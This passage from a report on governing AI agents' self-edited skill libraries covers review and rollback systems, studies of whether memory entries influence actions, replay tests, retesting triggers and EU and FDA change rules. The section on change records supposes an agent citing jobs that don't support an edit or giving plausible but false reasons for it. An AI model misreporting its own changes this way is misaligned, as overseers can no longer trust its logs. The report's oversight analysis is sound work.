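Li describes two ways to build such a release into the software. Some systems log a proposed edit and apply it only after it passes a check. Others develop a shadow copy of the library while the agent works from the main one, then switch the agent to the copy. Systems that edit entries in place need to store old versions separately to be able to undo changes.

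*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full system for recording, reviewing and undoing changes. It stores source material separately from skills and links both in a graph with test results, uses and earlier versions. Each change begins as a candidate. The system takes a snapshot, lists the differences, flags changes that could break other skills, then reviews and releases the candidate. A skill can later be marked "degraded", "deprecated" or "archived" without being deleted.

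By default, agents carry out all of this, including the review, but a person can overrule them at any point. Huang and colleagues tested the production stage on 125 documents, scripts, trajectories and other sources. The system produced candidates from 99 of them, and all 99 became governed skills, so the test contains no example of the process rejecting a candidate. Their evidence for the later stages is one skill that they followed from creation through repair to the archive. They acknowledge that they haven't measured the effect on agents' work, or how the system behaves with tens of thousands of skills.

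*SkillsVote* examines the evidence for a change more closely. Before a job, a separate agent searches the library and records which skills it gives to the working agent. After the job, the system divides the trajectory into subtasks, each with one objective and at most one skill. It then judges whether each outcome was due to the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can lead to a change, and the system makes the smallest edit that the evidence supports.

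Liu and colleagues compared this with a method that turns finished trajectories into skills without such attribution. Across three models and two benchmarks, *SkillsVote* scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher than having no skills, while the simpler method scored anywhere from 4.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher. The steadier result fits the case for attribution, though most of the differences are small. A drawback of the rule is that the agent can't correct a skill directly from a failed job, so the €400 invoice would change nothing until the agent handled a similar one correctly.

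Neither system determines whether an old entry should still run. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before using it and seldom record whether the agent is still authorised to run it. One exception it cites is SkillNB, which stores procedures as versioned notebooks with checks and a fallback if a check fails.

### Whether an entry influenced the action

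A job record can show that `compare-goods` was in the context window when the agent approved the invoice, but the agent might have ignored freight even without that entry. Xu and colleagues examined how often agents use the entries they receive. They studied 8,000 attempts at software repairs by an agent running on GPT-6 Luna with three memory systems. A language model compared each delivered entry with what the agent could already see, and then followed the rest of the trajectory. It credited an entry with an action only on evidence such as the action's use of a specific detail that no earlier source had supplied.

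Most delivered entries were irrelevant to the task, and the agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. On average, it acted on 4% or less of the entries in a delivery. An auditor who blamed every entry in the log would be wrong about nearly all of them, at least with systems like these, which deliver many entries unasked or as search previews. The share of entries the agent acts on should be higher where it opens one skill on purpose.

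The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge found that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and it couldn't determine the effect of the other 213. In about half of the 714 cases, the agent first acted on the entry in a later step than the one in which it arrived, so an auditor has to read past the next few actions. The outcome of the job is a poor guide to whether an entry helped, because 89 of the 383 attempts in which an entry helped still failed, and five of the 16 attempts with a harmful entry succeeded. Each verdict rests on a model's reading of one trajectory. Xu and colleagues say the verdicts describe what happened and don't establish what the agent would have done without the entry.

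Changing the entries gives more direct evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this with four systems that learn from experience. Performance usually fell sharply when they replaced raw trajectories with irrelevant ones, but often hardly changed when they corrupted the written lessons. ReasoningBank, one of the four systems, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate on web tasks, but replacing their text with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters had little effect. So an agent can do better with a lesson in its prompt without relying on the lesson's content. However, individual actions may have changed even where the average didn't, and the experiments on stored experience and refusals found that content did matter there.

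For one suspicious action, the wholesaler can replay the job from just before the decision. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a procedure that restores the same state of the agent and its tools, then continues once with the original memory and once with the suspect part neutralised. It does this three times and goes by the majority. The method will miss weak influences. If an entry changes the action in 20% of replays, the chance of seeing the change in at least two out of three is about

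$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 0.10$$

A replay is also possible only if the harness saved the starting state. For an invoice, that state is the portal's pages and the purchase order as they were at the time, so the wholesaler should save both whenever the agent is about to approve a payment above some amount.

As in pruning, duplicates can hide an entry's influence. If two entries contain the instruction to ignore freight, the replay has to remove both to reveal their effect. *MemCredit* (2026) addresses this by measuring each memory's influence alongside different sets of other memories.

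### Who writes the record and who reads it

An agent that writes its own change record can get it wrong. It may cite a job that doesn't support the change, or give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. The harness should fill in everything it can observe, such as the time, the model, the old and new text, the files the agent had open and the test results. The agent can add its reasons in a separate field, but it shouldn't be able to write to the rest of the log. A person who wants to confirm the evidence still has to open the cited jobs.

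Reviewing 40 changes a day at five minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Few wholesalers will pay for this, and a reviewer who approves almost everything will soon stop reading closely.

The simplest remedy is to make fewer changes by collecting evidence for a week and revising each entry once. The reviewer can also concentrate on changes that drop a condition, affect payments or come from outside. If six of the 40 daily changes do, reviewing them takes half an hour. Another half hour covers six of the other 34, so a bad change among those 34 has an 18% chance of being reviewed. Sampling at this rate won't keep bad changes out and gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 120 sampled changes over a month, the true rate could still be 2.5%, or nearly one bad change a day.

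### When to test the whole library again

A full retest runs the agent with and without the library on held-out jobs, along with the cases where it should stop or refuse. It is too expensive to repeat after each change. The following triggers are a proposal, and only some of them rest on experiments:

| Trigger | Basis |
|---|---|
| The model changes | Evidence: the same spreadsheet skill helped one model and hurt another |
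| The search method or embedding model changes | Evidence: both changed results although the entries stayed the same |
| Rewrites accumulate | Evidence that harm can build up over dozens to hundreds of updates; judgement on the number, perhaps 30 |
| The clerk gets far more invoices than usual | Arithmetic on normal variation; judgement on the threshold |
| Ten new entries since the last comparison | Judgement |
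| An entry affects payments, permissions or refusals | Judgement, with support from the experiments on weakened refusals |
| Three months have passed | Judgement |

When the supplier's portal changes, the wholesaler needs to retest only the entries that use it. Between full retests, it can rely on the tests of individual entries, as long as it doesn't present the last full result as applying to the current library.

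### Legal duties on systems that change

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", and must support monitoring after sale and during use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. It doesn't mention library versions, but without a record of them it would be hard to tell when a self-changing agent had become a different system.

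These duties apply later than originally planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging rule now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses. Annex I products include medical devices and machinery. Checking suppliers' invoices probably falls under neither annex, but the rule would affect the wholesaler if it used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

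Articles 19 and 26 of the Act set a general minimum of six months for keeping logs. That may be too short for a library. If a faulty change in March affects only the year-end statement, no one will look for the cause until nine months later.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Neither article mentions libraries. However, the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that may adapt after deployment and doesn't limit adaptation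 to changes in weights, so a provider would be unwise to assume that editing text files doesn't count.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. Under its December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

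Both systems exempt changes that the developer planned. The FDA reviews the plan before the device reaches the market, but under the EU Act the provider of a hiring tool normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

An agent that may write any entry fits poorly into either system, because nobody can describe its changes in advance. A provider could instead define which kinds of entries the agent may write. For the hiring agent, a plan might allow new lessons on reading unfamiliar document formats, provided each passes fixed tests, including a comparison of results across groups of applicants. It could exclude any entry that changes how the agent ranks people. It is an open question whether regulators would accept a plan that describes kinds of entries without listing each one.
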